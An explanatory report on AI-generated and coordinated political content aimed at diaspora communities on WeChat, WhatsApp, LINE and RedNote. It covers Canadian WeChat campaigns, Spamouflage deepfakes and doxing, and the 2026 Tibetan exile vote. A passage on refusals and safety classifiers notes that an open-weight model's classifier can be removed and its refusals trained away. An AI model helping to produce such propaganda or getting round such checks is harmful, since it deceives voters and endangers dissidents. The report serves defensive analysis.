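# AI-generated political content aimed at diaspora communities in non-English channels

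## Diaspora audiences, their messaging apps and where AI content can be stopped

A diaspora is made up of people who live outside a country or homeland to which they or their families keep ties, whether or not they can vote there. Many of them follow politics in a language that few journalists or election officials in their host country can read. They get much of their news through phone apps such as WeChat, WhatsApp, LINE and RedNote, often from a relative who forwards it. This makes them a convenient target for influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind them. Such operations predate generative AI, and some well-documented ones did not use it. AI has mainly made it easier to write fluently in somebody else's language.

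### Who the audiences are

Emigrants who have become citizens of their host country can vote there, as can their children. A Chinese Canadian in Vancouver, for example, can vote for a member of parliament. False stories aimed at these voters concern the host country's candidates, so its authorities have a clear reason to investigate, but they need someone to show them a translation first.

Other emigrants vote in the country they left. About 304 million people lived outside their country of birth in 2024, according to *Democracy on the move* (2025), a survey of voting from abroad by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that works on elections. Of the 216 countries and territories in its database, 52 offer their citizens no way to vote from abroad. India and Ireland limit postal voting to small groups such as government employees, and Ghana had a law on voting abroad but had not put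 it into practice. The number of migrants is therefore a poor guide to the number of voters, especially since it includes children and people who have given up their old citizenship.

Exile communities hold their own elections, the best known of which is the Tibetan one. Tibetans outside Tibet elect a political leader, the Sikyong, and 45 members of a parliament based in Dharamsala, India. For the 2026 elections, 91,042 people registered, 34,293 of them outside the Indian subcontinent, according to *Free, fair and transparent Tibetan parliamentary election spotlights success of Tibetan democracy* (2026) by the advocacy group International Campaign for Tibet. A candidate for Sikyong who wins more than 60% of the vote in the first round takes office without a second round. In February, the Central Tibetan Administration (2026) announced that 51,140 people had taken part and that the incumbent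 had won 61.025%. If each of them cast one valid vote, he passed the threshold by roughly 500 votes. In an electorate that small, a false story could matter even if few people believed it.

One person can belong to more than one of these audiences. A Tibetan with a Canadian passport may vote for both Canada's parliament and the Tibetan parliament-in-exile in Dharamsala, and may read about both in the same chat group.

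### What each app lets its operator see

WeChat, owned by the Chinese company Tencent, is hard to avoid for anyone with family in China. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab wrote in *Privacy in the WeChat Ecosystem Explained* (2023) that diaspora members use it out of necessity. In an older survey of Mandarin speakers in Australia, cited in Human Rights Watch's *How China's Censorship Machine Crosses Borders* (2019), 60% named WeChat as their main source of news, and 22% regularly turned to mainstream Australian media.

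The app contains two services. People with mainland Chinese phone numbers use Weixin, under Chinese terms, and people with other numbers use WeChat. According to WeChat, both sets of terms apply when the two groups interact. *Steps to Protect Your Privacy*, a WeChat policy updated in April 2026, lists official accounts, which publish articles to subscribers, among Weixin's services. So a reader in Toronto with a Canadian number who opens an official account's article about a Toronto candidate is using a service run by a company in Shenzhen.

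Private and group chats on WeChat lack end-to-end encryption, which would let only the sender and recipients read a message. WeChat encrypts them only on the way to and from Tencent's servers, according to *Protecting point-to-point messaging apps*, a comparison of WeChat, WhatsApp and Telegram by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. WeChat states that it deletes chat text from its servers within 72 hours and images and files after 120 hours, and that it processes users' content to check it against its rules.

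Tencent uses this access for political censorship. For accounts registered with Chinese numbers, its servers check each message against a list of banned terms and drop any that match, without notifying the sender or recipient. Overseas accounts seemed to be exempt from these checks until Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020) reported experiments showing that Tencent inspected their chats too. The researchers made pairs of images, one politically sensitive and one harmless, that shared the same digital fingerprint. They sent the sensitive image between two overseas accounts. WeChat then blocked the harmless image when one Chinese account sent it to another, which could happen only if Tencent had inspected the overseas chat and stored the fingerprint. The method worked for images and documents but did not show whether Tencent monitors chat text in the same way. Overseas accounts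 are not fully exempt from censorship either. NPR spoke to three US citizens who had registered with US numbers but could not send messages to WeChat groups or found their accounts frozen.

Tencent also removes articles from official accounts. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) examined which of tens of thousands of public posts disappeared. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, described how a speech by India's prime minister vanished from the Indian embassy's account. These filters target content that is sensitive in China, so they can miss a lie about a Canadian candidate. DFRLab found misleading political narratives on public WeChat accounts in the United States.

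Meta's WhatsApp encrypts personal chats end to end by default, so it cannot read them and instead limits how messages spread. In its 2024 answers for Mozilla's *WhatsApp Responds to Our Elections Questions*, it said that a message forwarded at least five times in succession can be sent on to only one chat at a time, and that such messages fell by over 70% when the limit began. It also labels these messages and bans more than 8 million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, had asked for tighter limits during elections. WhatsApp refused, partly because limits on one country's users would miss people messaging from overseas.

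*Don't Break the Chain*, a study of about 10 million messages in public Brazilian WhatsApp groups, found that 59% of the duplicated content that should have carried the "forwarded many times" label did not. Users can also bypass the forwarding limits. By contrast, Meta can read and moderate WhatsApp Channels, which broadcast to anyone who follows them. Under the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), Meta must assess and reduce risks such as electoral manipulation on Channels, but this duty does not cover private messaging.

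LINE, the dominant messaging app in Taiwan, is similar to WhatsApp. The *LINE Encryption Report* (2025), published by the app's Japanese owner, LY Corporation, states that end-to-end encryption covers one-to-one chats and groups of up to 50 people. It doesn't cover larger groups, or any chat once a bot account, such as an interpreting service, joins. Even in encrypted chats, LINE's servers receive the addresses of links to build preview pictures, though the company states that it uses the addresses for nothing else.

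RedNote, known in China as Xiaohongshu, is mainly a feed of public pictures, short videos and notes rather than a messaging app. Users find posts by keyword or through recommendations. Its operator can read and remove any post. Like every platform operating in China, RedNote is liable under Chinese law for the content it hosts.

| Where the content is | Who can read it | Who can search for it | Who can remove or block it |
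|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat official account | Anyone, and Tencent | Users and outside researchers | Tencent or the account's owner |
| WeChat private or group chat | Members, and Tencent's servers in transit | Members | Tencent, before delivery |
| WhatsApp private or group chat | Members | Members | The sender or a group administrator; WhatsApp can only ban accounts |
| WhatsApp Channel | Anyone, and Meta | Users, by channel | Meta or the channel's owner |
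| LINE chat of up to 50 people | Members | Members | The sender; LINE can only act on accounts |
| RedNote public post | Users, and RedNote | Users | RedNote or the author |

### The path of one false article

Suppose a candidate named Mei Tan is running for parliament in a suburb with many Chinese-speaking voters. Someone who wants her to lose asks an AI model for a 600-word news story in Chinese that falsely reports she has promised to close the weekend language schools.

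The model can stop the article by refusing the request. It has little to go on beyond the wording of the request and the earlier conversation. These do not establish who is asking, and the model may have no information about a minor candidate's views on language schools. If the operator admits that the story is false, there is a clear reason to refuse. If he presents it as fact and asks only for a translation or a livelier opening, the request looks like ordinary work for a local newspaper.

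Many AI companies add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. It works from much the same text as the main model, so it lacks the same information about Tan. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. If 100 of 10,000 requests about politics seek a false article, a classifier with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 20% catches 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless requests, so about seven in ten of its flags are wrong. A stricter setting would catch more requests for false articles, but it would also block more requests from journalists, translators and campaign volunteers.

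An average can also hide a language in which the classifier barely works. If a test contains 950 harmful requests in English and 50 in Tibetan, and the classifier misses 10% of the English and 60% of the Tibetan, the overall false negative rate is 12.5%. Anyone who read only that figure would think Tibetan speakers had nearly the same protection as English speakers.

Investigators at the AI company have a wider view because they can look across weeks of an account's activity. They may notice that the person asking about Tan has also ordered forty comments in the voices of forty different parents, or that several accounts share a payment card. But they usually start investigating after the model has written the article, and once the operator copies the text out, they can't tell from their own records where he published it or whether anyone read it. If he has downloaded an open-weight model,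 one whose files are free for anyone to run, they have no company account to examine. He can also remove the classifier and train the model to stop refusing.

The operator now publishes the story on a WeChat official account that presents itself as a community newspaper, and copies it to RedNote. The platform's moderators can read the article, see who registered the account and watch how the story spreads, but they can't see the operator's conversation with the AI model. Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content help only if a label or technical trace survives, and pasted text carries no obvious trace. Moderators would also need to know something about school policy in a foreign suburb to recognise the story as false. They can often establish that an account is inauthentic, meaning that it misrepresents who runs it or why, more easily than they can establish that a claim is false.

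Once an aunt forwards the link to the family's group chat on WhatsApp or LINE, the platform can't see the conversation unless a member reports it. WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone* explains that a report gives the company the last five messages from the reported sender or group, while LINE receives the suspicious part of the chat. Outside researchers rely on interviews with users or on group members who share messages with them.

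The remaining people who can stop the article are its readers. A nephew in the group can look up what Tan has said, and his relatives are more likely to trust him than a moderator they have never met. He cannot see who ordered the article or whether a machine wrote it, but he can show that it is wrong without knowing either. In Taiwan he could send the text to LINE Fact Checker, an account that relays fact-checking organisations' verdicts on whether an item is fake, true or partially true. It had over 860,000 followers by October 2024, according to LY Corporation's *How Accurate Is This Information?* (2025). The service answers repeated rumours automatically, but its partners still need a significant amount of time to check a new claim. One of those partners is Taiwan's government, which a sceptical relative might not accept as a judge of political stories.

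Splice, which covers media in Asia, reported that young Taiwanese often find it awkward to confront older relatives in family chats. On WeChat, a correction may also fail to arrive. If it contains a banned combination of words, relatives with Chinese phone numbers will not receive it, and nobody will learn that it was blocked. Even neutral combinations can be banned. Citizen Lab found that WeChat had blocked messages that mentioned both the US Centers for Disease Control and the coronavirus.

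### False, coordinated, AI-generated, effective

Reports about such articles often fail to separate four claims. The first is that the content is false, which can be settled with public records such as Tan's speeches, her manifesto or the minutes of a meeting. Those records would not show whether an angry parent misunderstood her or a paid team invented the promise. Proving coordination requires evidence about behaviour, such as accounts that post the same text within minutes of one another or share an administrator. That evidence would not show that a story is false, because coordinated campaigns can also spread true ones.

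The AI company's own record of the request is the best evidence that AI produced an article. Flaws in a video can also show that it was AI-generated. Smooth prose is very weak evidence, since people write smoothly too.

*Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025), a report by Canada's signals intelligence agency, Communications Security Establishment Canada, found 102 reported cases of generative AI being used to interfere with or influence elections in 2023 and 2024. The cases affected 41 of 151 elections. The agency could not attribute most of the campaigns to a specific actor, so the total is of little use for estimating how many were the work of foreign states. The agency also described how, before Canada's 2021 election, actors with known or likely links to the Chinese state spread disinformation without using AI about politicians they considered hostile to China.

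The claim that an article changed votes is the hardest to support, because it requires evidence of who read the article and how they would otherwise have voted, which view counts don't provide. The Canadian agency judged it likely that most foreign AI-generated content gains little visibility in democratic societies, but noted that popular commentators sometimes spread an item much further. That judgement is easier to check for public posts than for family chats, where outsiders can't count the readers.

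## WeChat articles about Canadian politicians, 2021 to 2025

The invented story about Mei Tan resembles a real one that circulated before Canada's federal election of 20 September 2021. It targeted Kenny Chiu, the Conservative member of parliament for Steveston–Richmond East, an electoral district near Vancouver with a large Chinese Canadian community. That April, Chiu had introduced a bill to set up a registry of people and organisations acting for foreign governments. The bill did not mention China. As Kolga and Lau explained for DisinfoWatch, a Canadian group that tracks disinformation, only those whose activities a foreign state directed or controlled would have had to register, whatever their ethnicity.

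Chinese-language outlets in Ontario gave a different account. On 6 September a radio station, 105.9 Yes My Radio, published an anonymous post warning that any person or group with ties to China might count as its spokesperson and have to register. A news site published a revised version two days later. On 9 September the newspaper Today Commercial News ran an anonymous article claiming that Chiu wanted to suppress the Chinese Canadian community. The paper had not spoken to him, and it encouraged readers to share the article. This chronology comes from the *Final Report* (2025) of the Foreign Interference Commission, a public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue.

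The next day a WeChat account whose name means "Toronto consulate" put the article third in its daily news briefing, after an item about a new digital identity card. An employee of HuayiNet, a private translation firm that works closely with Chinese consulates, ran the account, according to DFRLab's *China-linked WeChat accounts spread disinformation in advance of 2021 Canadian election*. The account's "consulate certified" badge referred to the firm's status as a service provider, not to the news. A hurried reader could easily have mistaken the briefing for an official warning.

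Chiu tried to reply, but Chinese-language outlets did not carry his answer. He told the inquiry that Chinese Canadian volunteers stopped coming forward. In the same weeks, WeChat accounts spread claims that his party's leader, Erin O'Toole, would ban WeChat and break off relations with China.

Nobody has proved that the Chinese government ordered these stories. Canada's Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections (SITE) Task Force, which draws on the country's intelligence agencies, foreign ministry and federal police, saw signs of coordination. Different outlets had published similar material at nearly the same time, and some of it echoed Chinese state propaganda. But the task force could not rule out that people had spread the stories on their own initiative. Hogue found strong indicators of Chinese involvement but no definitive link. She also said that people who want to help Beijing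 often know what to do without instructions, in which case there would be no order for investigators to find.

Investigators at the Office of the Commissioner of Canada Elections (2024) looked for breaches of election law and did not find enough evidence to open a formal investigation. The ban on undue foreign influence covers spending money to promote or oppose a candidate directly and committing an offence to influence voters, but not exaggerating or misrepresenting a candidate's bill. Interviewees described a widespread fear that a Conservative victory would lead Chinese authorities to obstruct travel or to punish relatives and businesses in China, but none would name a voter whom the stories had affected.

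Chiu lost by nine points, a swing of more than 15 points since the previous election. For most of September the polling site 338Canada had projected that he would win. Kolga and Lau thought such a fast change was unusual but accepted that the projection might have been wrong. Another possible cause was the Conservative platform, which was hard on China at a time of rising anti-Asian hatred. A group of Chinese Canadian Conservatives blamed the party's stance for its losses.

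The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian university project, surveyed people of Chinese descent before and after the vote. It found no evidence of a significant effect on the election overall but could not exclude an effect in individual ridings. Hogue's Foreign Interference Commission found a "reasonable possibility" that the stories had affected the result in Chiu's riding, but could not say more because ballots are secret. It was confident that foreign interference had not decided who governed. The Liberals won 160 seats to the Conservatives' 119, and O'Toole agreed that too few ridings were affected to have changed which party governed.

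### Michael Chong and Chrystia Freeland

During the 2021 campaign, a panel of five senior civil servants decided against a public warning, partly because it thought Chiu's own posts had corrected the record. Hogue was unconvinced, because a false story may have done its damage by the time it fades. Over the next four years, officials became more willing to speak publicly and found clearer signs of Chinese state involvement.

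Between 4 and 13 May 2023, WeChat accounts published false or misleading stories about Michael Chong, another Conservative member of parliament, mostly about his background, political positions and family heritage. Analysts judged it "highly probable" that China had played a role, according to Global Affairs Canada's *WeChat account activity targeting Canadian parliamentarian suggests likely foreign state involvement*. About a third of the accounts were known state media or had likely links to the state. The other two thirds were anonymous and had never before published news about Canadian politics. The accounts posted at similar times, and the volume of posts jumped abnormally. Canada expelled a Chinese diplomat on 8 May, and China expelled a Canadian one the next day.

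Officials were more guarded in private. A memo drafted for the prime minister, the Privy Council Office's *GAC Rapid Response Mechanism Report WeChat Disinformation About MP Michael Chong* (2024), counted 75 accounts and 115 articles in the network and stressed that there was no conclusive evidence that the Chinese government was involved. In another version of the memo, the Privy Council Office reported the analysts' view that Beijing had at least known of the campaign and condoned it. Both statements can be true, because the analysts had worked only from public posts, which can show that accounts act together but seldom show who directed them.

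The next campaign began in late January 2025 and targeted Chrystia Freeland, a former finance minister who was running for the leadership of the governing Liberal Party. Over 30 WeChat news accounts took part. Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects information operation targeting a candidate* (2025), published on 7 February, traced the campaign's launch to WeChat's most popular news account, an anonymous blog, but cited only outside experts for the blog's connection to China. The strongest reason for suspecting the Chinese state was intelligence linking the blog to a Communist Party body, which officials made public two months later, after Liberals had chosen their leader, according to the SITE Task Force's *Threats to the Liberal Party of Canada 2025 leadership campaign* (2025).

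### Mark Carney and Youli-Youmian

The blog is a WeChat official account called Youli-Youmian. Its subscribers can forward articles to a chat or post them on Moments, a feed that only their contacts can see. In February 2023, the website China Digital Times reported that Chinese state-owned companies frequently assigned employees to share Youli-Youmian's posts.

Mark Carney won the Liberal leadership on 9 March 2025. The next day Youli-Youmian published a favourable article presenting him as a "tough guy" whom the United States would have to face. On 25 March, two days after Carney called a general election, it switched to criticising his experience and credentials. Canadian officials saw spikes on both dates in what they believed to be coordinated activity, according to the SITE Task Force's *Information operation on WeChat targeting the 45th General Election*.

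A group of 30 smaller accounts, of a kind officials described as bot-like, reposted the articles of 25 March over four days. They published nothing original and often reposted Youli-Youmian's articles in sequence, only minutes apart, in some cases for days. Their copies drew far fewer readers than the originals but kept the articles in WeChat's feeds and made them easier to find. The amplified articles received between 85,000 and 130,000 interactions and an estimated 1 to 3 million views. Posts by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, average about 30,000 interactions.

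The mixture of praise and criticism makes it hard to say which result the operation intended. The SITE Task Force described an attempt to mould perceptions of Carney but did not name a party that China wanted to win. That fits the inquiry's description of China as "party agnostic", which DFRLab's *An existential threat* (2025) highlighted. A story about a Canadian leader standing up to Washington can serve Beijing's interests even if it also helps that leader.

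The posting pattern is good evidence of coordination. The connection to the Chinese state rests mainly on intelligence reports, which link Youli-Youmian to the Communist Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the body that oversees China's police and courts. Canada has not published those reports, so outsiders cannot check them. Even if the account is linked to the commission, that would not show that the commission ordered these articles. In April 2025 the task force assessed that the operation was intended to influence Chinese communities in Canada. It was more tentative in the Privy Council Office's later *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025), which states that the link suggested potential interference that "could have been aimed at" those communities.

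China denied any role. The Deep Dive's *China Denies Role in WeChat Campaign Targeting Canada’s Carney* reports that a spokesperson for its embassy in Ottawa called the accusation "absurd and unjustified" and objected that Canada was blaming a government for individual remarks on social media. This objection does not explain the 30 accounts, though it would be a fair reply in a case about one blogger's opinions. Somebody outside the government could in principle have organised the accounts.

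This time officials told the public during the campaign, briefing journalists on 7 April, three weeks before the vote. They published their findings in simplified and traditional Chinese as well as English and French. They also raised the matter with the Liberals, Chinese diplomats and Tencent.

### Worldwide views and Canadian voters

The figures for these campaigns sound large, but all of them are worldwide.

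| Target | Dates | Accounts found | Interactions | Estimated worldwide audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Chong | 4–13 May 2023 | 75 | No figure published | 2 to 5 million users |
| Chrystia Freeland | 29 January–3 February 2025 | Over 30 | Over 140,000 | 2 to 3 million users |
| Mark Carney | Spikes on 10 and 25 March 2025 | Youli-Youmian and 30 smaller accounts | 85,000 to 130,000 | 1 to 3 million views |

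The task force said in its after-action report on the election, published by the Privy Council Office, that it could not confirm how many of the Carney interactions or views came from Canada. WeChat has over 1.3 billion monthly users, but Tencent has not disclosed how many live in Canada. The usual figure of just over a million comes from marketing firms.

If every WeChat user in the world had been equally likely to open the Carney articles, a million users in Canada would have accounted for about one view in 1,300, or between 800 and 2,300 views. People in Canada are presumably more interested in their own prime minister than users elsewhere are. If they were 50 times as likely to open the articles, they would have accounted for between about 37,000 and 111,000 views. These are rough estimates, and nobody outside Tencent has the data to choose between them. Both include repeat views and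 views by students and other residents who cannot vote.

Tencent gave Canadian officials reason to expect that few readers in Canada had seen the Chong stories. On a call about the stories in September 2023, its representatives said that users in Canada had to opt in to a feature central to the Canadian findings, and that WeChat did not promote such content to them by default. *GAC Introductory Meeting with Tencent on WeChat and Information Manipulation* (Green, Sutherland and colleagues, 2023), an email exchange between officials, includes the notes of that call. Tencent had an interest in playing down the problem, and it also said that it could not find the activity and had received no complaints from users. It offered to stop the kind of content Canada had flagged from reaching Canadians, while leaving it visible elsewhere. By its own account, then, the company could treat readers in Canada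 separately, which suggests that it could also count them.

The interaction figures may also overstate interest in the articles. If state-owned companies told their staff to share the posts, some of the activity came from employees in China doing their jobs. On the other hand, view counts would miss a screenshot sent to a family chat in Richmond. Chinese Canadian voters are also concentrated in a small number of ridings, where a few thousand readers could matter in a close race.

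The panel of senior civil servants concluded that none of the incidents it reviewed in 2025 had a material impact on the election. The panel was judging whether Canada could still hold a free and fair vote. Officials did not measure how the articles affected individual voters.

### What AI would add

The task force did not say in its official account of the Carney operation that the articles were AI-generated. Before the election, it had thought China highly likely to use AI-enabled tools. Afterwards, according to the Privy Council Office, it reported no significant use of generative AI by hostile states against the election and found their methods broadly similar to those used in earlier elections. A writer could still have used a chatbot for a first draft, but there is no public evidence that anyone at Youli-Youmian did, and the case should not count as an example of AI-generated propaganda.

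Some of the English-language political content about Carney was plainly AI-made. The hashtag #CarneyLies received over 100 million views on X between 27 February and 10 March 2025. DFRLab found that many users who posted under it added mocking pictures made with Grok, X's AI tool, and that some of these pictures still carried its watermark. DFRLab did not show that a hidden organiser was behind the hashtag. Officials did have evidence of a hidden organiser on WeChat, but they had no evidence that AI was used there.

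Youli-Youmian would gain little from AI's most obvious benefit, fluent Chinese, because its writers are already fluent. A language model also could not supply the account's millions of readers or the employees who share its posts at work. Part of the campaign against Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate in Toronto and a Hong Kong democracy activist, required no writing at all. During the 2025 election, the task force found that some Chinese platforms filtered searches for his name in Chinese characters, so users saw only information about a Hong Kong arrest warrant and a bounty of HK$1 million.

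AI would be more useful to the 30 smaller accounts. Investigators detected them partly because they copied the same articles in the same order. A model could rewrite each article 30 times, so a search for matching text would find fewer copies. It could also write separate versions for readers from Hong Kong and recent arrivals from the mainland, or add details about a particular riding from months of local English-language news. Operators could also produce video, as others did with deepfakes of Chinese-language commentators in Canada. The accounts would still have to avoid posting within minutes of one another, and better writing alone would not bring them more readers.

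A refusal by an AI model would therefore have been a minor inconvenience to Youli-Youmian, because its staff could have written the articles themselves. It would be a bigger obstacle for an operator who wanted to reach Chinese Canadian voters but could not write Chinese and had nobody else to do it.

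## Spamouflage deepfakes in Canada and Tibetan-language articles on an exile election

Unlike Youli-Youmian, which had millions of readers and has not been shown to have used AI, Spamouflage has hardly any readers, but investigators have repeatedly found AI-generated pictures, video and text in its posts. Spamouflage, also called Dragonbridge, is a long-running network of inauthentic accounts that researchers and governments attribute to China. Its name blends "spam" and "camouflage". The accounts, some new and others hijacked, post propaganda among harmless human-interest material on X, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and other platforms.

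The evidence linking Spamouflage to the Chinese state comes largely from two disclosures in 2023. In April the US Justice Department charged 34 officers of China's national police, alleging that a police task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group served as a troll farm to attack Chinese dissidents. Prosecutors believed that all the defendants lived in China, so a trial is unlikely. In August Meta connected clusters of accounts that researchers had long suspected of being one operation, and linked them to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. Meta has data on its own accounts that outsiders never see. Most later investigators have shown only that new accounts resemble or overlap with Spamouflage, and have relied on the earlier findings to connect them to the police.

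### Liu Xin, 2023

Liu Xin, a critic of the Chinese government, lives in Burnaby, near Vancouver. In 2023 his Chinese-language YouTube channel had 164,000 subscribers. That summer, videos appeared in which he seemed to make crude sexual accusations against Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. The videos were deepfakes, made with AI to show Liu saying things he had never said.

The operators posted the accusations as replies under politicians' own posts. *CCP using information operations to harass Canadian politicians* (2023), by the Australian security think tank ASPI, traced about 2,000 inauthentic accounts that published more than 15,000 posts from 7 August. The posts, in English, French and Mandarin, targeted at least 50 politicians from the two largest parties, and about a quarter of the posts mentioned Trudeau. Under some politicians' posts on X, every reply came from the network.

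ASPI's analysts compared one of the videos with Liu's real ones. The backdrop was familiar, but at 23 and 28 seconds the chin of the added face slipped out of line with the face beneath it, and at 26 seconds the picture glitched. The skin also lacked Liu's wrinkles and blemishes. The analysts also noted that Liu had never uploaded a similar video about Trudeau to his channel, a kind of check that will still work when better software leaves fewer visual flaws. They judged that the video was probably the first publicly identified face swap in a Chinese Communist Party disinformation campaign abroad.

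Liu was a plausible choice for such a video. He has made unverified claims about affairs among China's leaders, according to CKPG Today's *China critic says he’s the target of deepfake ‘spamouflage’ attack by Beijing* (2023). He also claimed, without giving evidence, that Beijing had killed a Canadian Sikh leader to frame India. A politician's assistant who knew his reputation might have believed he was now spreading rumours about Trudeau.

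In *Probable PRC “Spamouflage” campaign targets dozens of Canadian Members of Parliament* (2023), RRM Canada, the unit of Global Affairs Canada that monitors foreign disinformation, wrote that the operation probably aimed to discredit the politicians and to make them distance themselves from Liu. Liu thought he was the main target. Citing a Chinese saying about killing with a borrowed knife, he said he believed the operators wanted the Canadian government to turn its back on him. Officials briefed him about the videos on 23 October, 11 weeks after the campaign began.

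The evidence for Chinese involvement was good but mostly indirect. The accounts tended to post between 9 am and 9 pm Beijing time. Some had earlier spread a story that a secret US "weather weapon" had caused the wildfires in Hawaii, and researchers had already tied that story to Chinese operations. RRM Canada called the attribution "probable". In a document released by the Foreign Interference Commission, officials wrote more cautiously that the accounts "could be" part of Spamouflage. China called the accusation a "blatant smear campaign", according to GZERO Media's *Spamouflage blitz muddies already murky waters*.

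### Ten targets from August 2024

A larger campaign began on 31 August 2024 and was still running when Canada disclosed it in March 2025. RRM Canada's *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’* reports that it targeted ten Mandarin speakers in Canada, including Liu. The operators again used deepfakes of him to accuse officials of corruption and affairs. They uploaded the videos to YouTube and TikTok, then posted links to them under other people's posts. On X, they targeted posts from nearly 100 Canadian accounts, of which 65 belonged to the federal government, including the police and the intelligence service, and 20 to news organisations. Some posts received hundreds of links.

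RRM Canada counted an average of 100 to 200 new posts a day and over 5,000 in total. At that rate, the network would have passed 5,000 posts in 25 to 50 days, so the total is either an undercount or covers only part of the six months. Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second ‘Spamouflage’ campaign targeting Canada-based Chinese-language commentators* (2025) describes the daily figure as 100 to 200 deepfakes, but there were presumably far fewer separate videos, because the accounts repeated two or three stories across hundreds of posts.

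The operators doxed the other nine people, publishing their home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses on a website. OpenAI had attributed the site to Spamouflage the previous spring. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) describes how the operators used the company's models to research social media activity, write posts and debug a previously unreported website.

One of the nine was Yao Zhang, an accountant by training who comments on Chinese politics on YouTube from Quebec. In September 2024 she began to find sexually explicit AI-generated images of herself online. She said in CBC's *‘I don’t know who I can trust,’ says Quebec YouTuber* (2025) that anonymous accounts had shared them under posts by the Canadian government and Trudeau. Other accounts copied her name and profile picture, probably to make her real account harder to find. The website published her date of birth and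 passport number. RRM Canada knew of no earlier case in which Spamouflage had used sexually explicit deepfakes against someone in Canada.

Both the videos and the explicit pictures had obvious distortions, so the analysts concluded that AI had generated them wholly or in part. Some accounts also had AI-generated profile pictures. RRM Canada took the clumsy grammar in the posts as a sign of online translation tools, so the grammar does not show that a chatbot wrote the text.

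This time RRM Canada attributed the campaign to China with high confidence. The campaign's methods matched those of earlier Spamouflage campaigns, down to stray Chinese characters in the text. That alone would be weak evidence, because anyone can copy methods, and RRM Canada had described Spamouflage in 2023 as a tactic or technique, not an entity. The accounts were better evidence, because some of those attacking Liu and Zhang had previously taken part in Spamouflage campaigns against the Dalai Lama and candidates in the 2024 US elections. An imitator would have needed to control those accounts as well as copy the methods.

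### Few viewers and serious harm

Almost nobody engaged with the posts. On X, nearly all of them received between 0 and 30 views and at most one like, share or comment. Even at 30 views each, 5,000 posts would total 150,000 views, compared with an estimated 1 to 3 million for the WeChat articles about Mark Carney. RRM Canada judged that the posts had minimal effect on the general public.

Low reach is not reassuring here, because persuading the public does not seem to have been the operators' main aim. RRM Canada thought they wanted to discredit and harass their targets, to swamp their accounts so that real users could not reach them, and to provoke the authorities into investigating Liu. The main audience for provoking an investigation was the staff who run government accounts, who may have received hundreds of notifications a day. Some of the posts threatened Liu directly, and one said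 he deserved to die.

Researchers call this digital transnational repression, which Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026), in *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, define as the use of digital technology by a state or its proxies to control, silence and punish dissent abroad. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who tracks Spamouflage, saw "no chance" that its accounts posing as US voters before the 2026 midterms would sway a real political conversation. He considers the network much more effective at suppressing information, partly because it so often harasses members of the Chinese diaspora, according to Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*.

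A sexual deepfake can hurt its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, reached the same judgement before the Canadian campaigns. Its assessment *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2024), which draws on information up to March 2022, says deepfakes that deceive nobody can still cause severe reputational damage and distress. Detection cannot always undo the damage, it says, especially when the content is embarrassing or explicit. Labelling one of Zhang's pictures "AI-generated" would tell viewers it was fake but would not remove it.

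Zhang told CBC that she had stopped all communication with the Chinese community because she no longer knew whom to trust. She hides where she lives. It's hard to say how much of this is due to the deepfakes, because she has also received death threats, and police in China pressured her aunt and grandmother after she visited Taiwan in 2024. The pictures arrived with her passport number and threats against her family, and the combination probably made each more frightening.

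Neither Liu nor Zhang stopped broadcasting, and Zhang's channel had 175,000 subscribers by the end of 2025. In that sense the operators failed, but the people most likely to give in are those who are not publicly known. If a student sees what happened to Zhang and decides not to start a channel, analysts have nothing to count. RRM Canada warned in 2023 that the attacks on politicians might dissuade diaspora communities from speaking out, but it did not try to measure this.

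Canada notified the targets, complained to the Chinese embassy and contacted the social media companies, which removed some of the content. New accounts kept appearing, and the doxing site was still online in December 2025. Similar attacks have continued elsewhere. In 2026 Laura Harth, an Italy-based campaigner who had helped expose unofficial Chinese police stations abroad, said Spamouflage had targeted her with sexual deepfakes. The Bureau's *She Exposed Beijing's Secret Police* reports that OpenAI had by then linked related harassment to a user connected to Chinese law enforcement.

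### The Tibetan vote of February 2026

The first round of the Tibetan exile elections, for Sikyong and parliament, took place on 1 February 2026. Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks and first described Spamouflage in 2019, found that the network had attacked candidates in articles published simultaneously in English and Tibetan on the blogging site Tumblr. On X, 103 coordinated accounts posted unflattering cartoons of candidates, using the same hashtags made from the candidates' names. YouTube videos and other articles claimed that the election commission had failed to investigate legitimate complaints.

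Graphika had high confidence that the Tumblr accounts belonged to Spamouflage. It expressed different degrees of certainty about AI's part in the campaign:

| Material | AI's role, according to Graphika |
|---|---|
| Tumblr articles in English and Tibetan | AI-generated |
| Cartoons of candidates on X | AI-generated |
| A poster on X urging people to vote, posted with negative texts about candidates | "Likely" AI-generated |
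| The volume of bilingual text and its fluent translation | AI tools "most likely" made this possible |

Its wording leaves open whether AI also generated the YouTube videos. Graphika did not explain how it identified the articles as AI-generated, how many there were or how many people read them. It also sells monitoring services to customers worried about such campaigns, which is a reason to want its methods explained.

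The firm was right to hedge its claim about volume and translation. It reasoned that few operators would otherwise have had the illustrators and translators to produce so much material about such a small election. That argument is weaker for China than for most groups, because China has millions of Tibetan speakers and its state media publish in Tibetan. A Chinese police unit could have found a translator, though a model would have been quicker and cheaper, and the operators would not have had to involve a Tibetan colleague.

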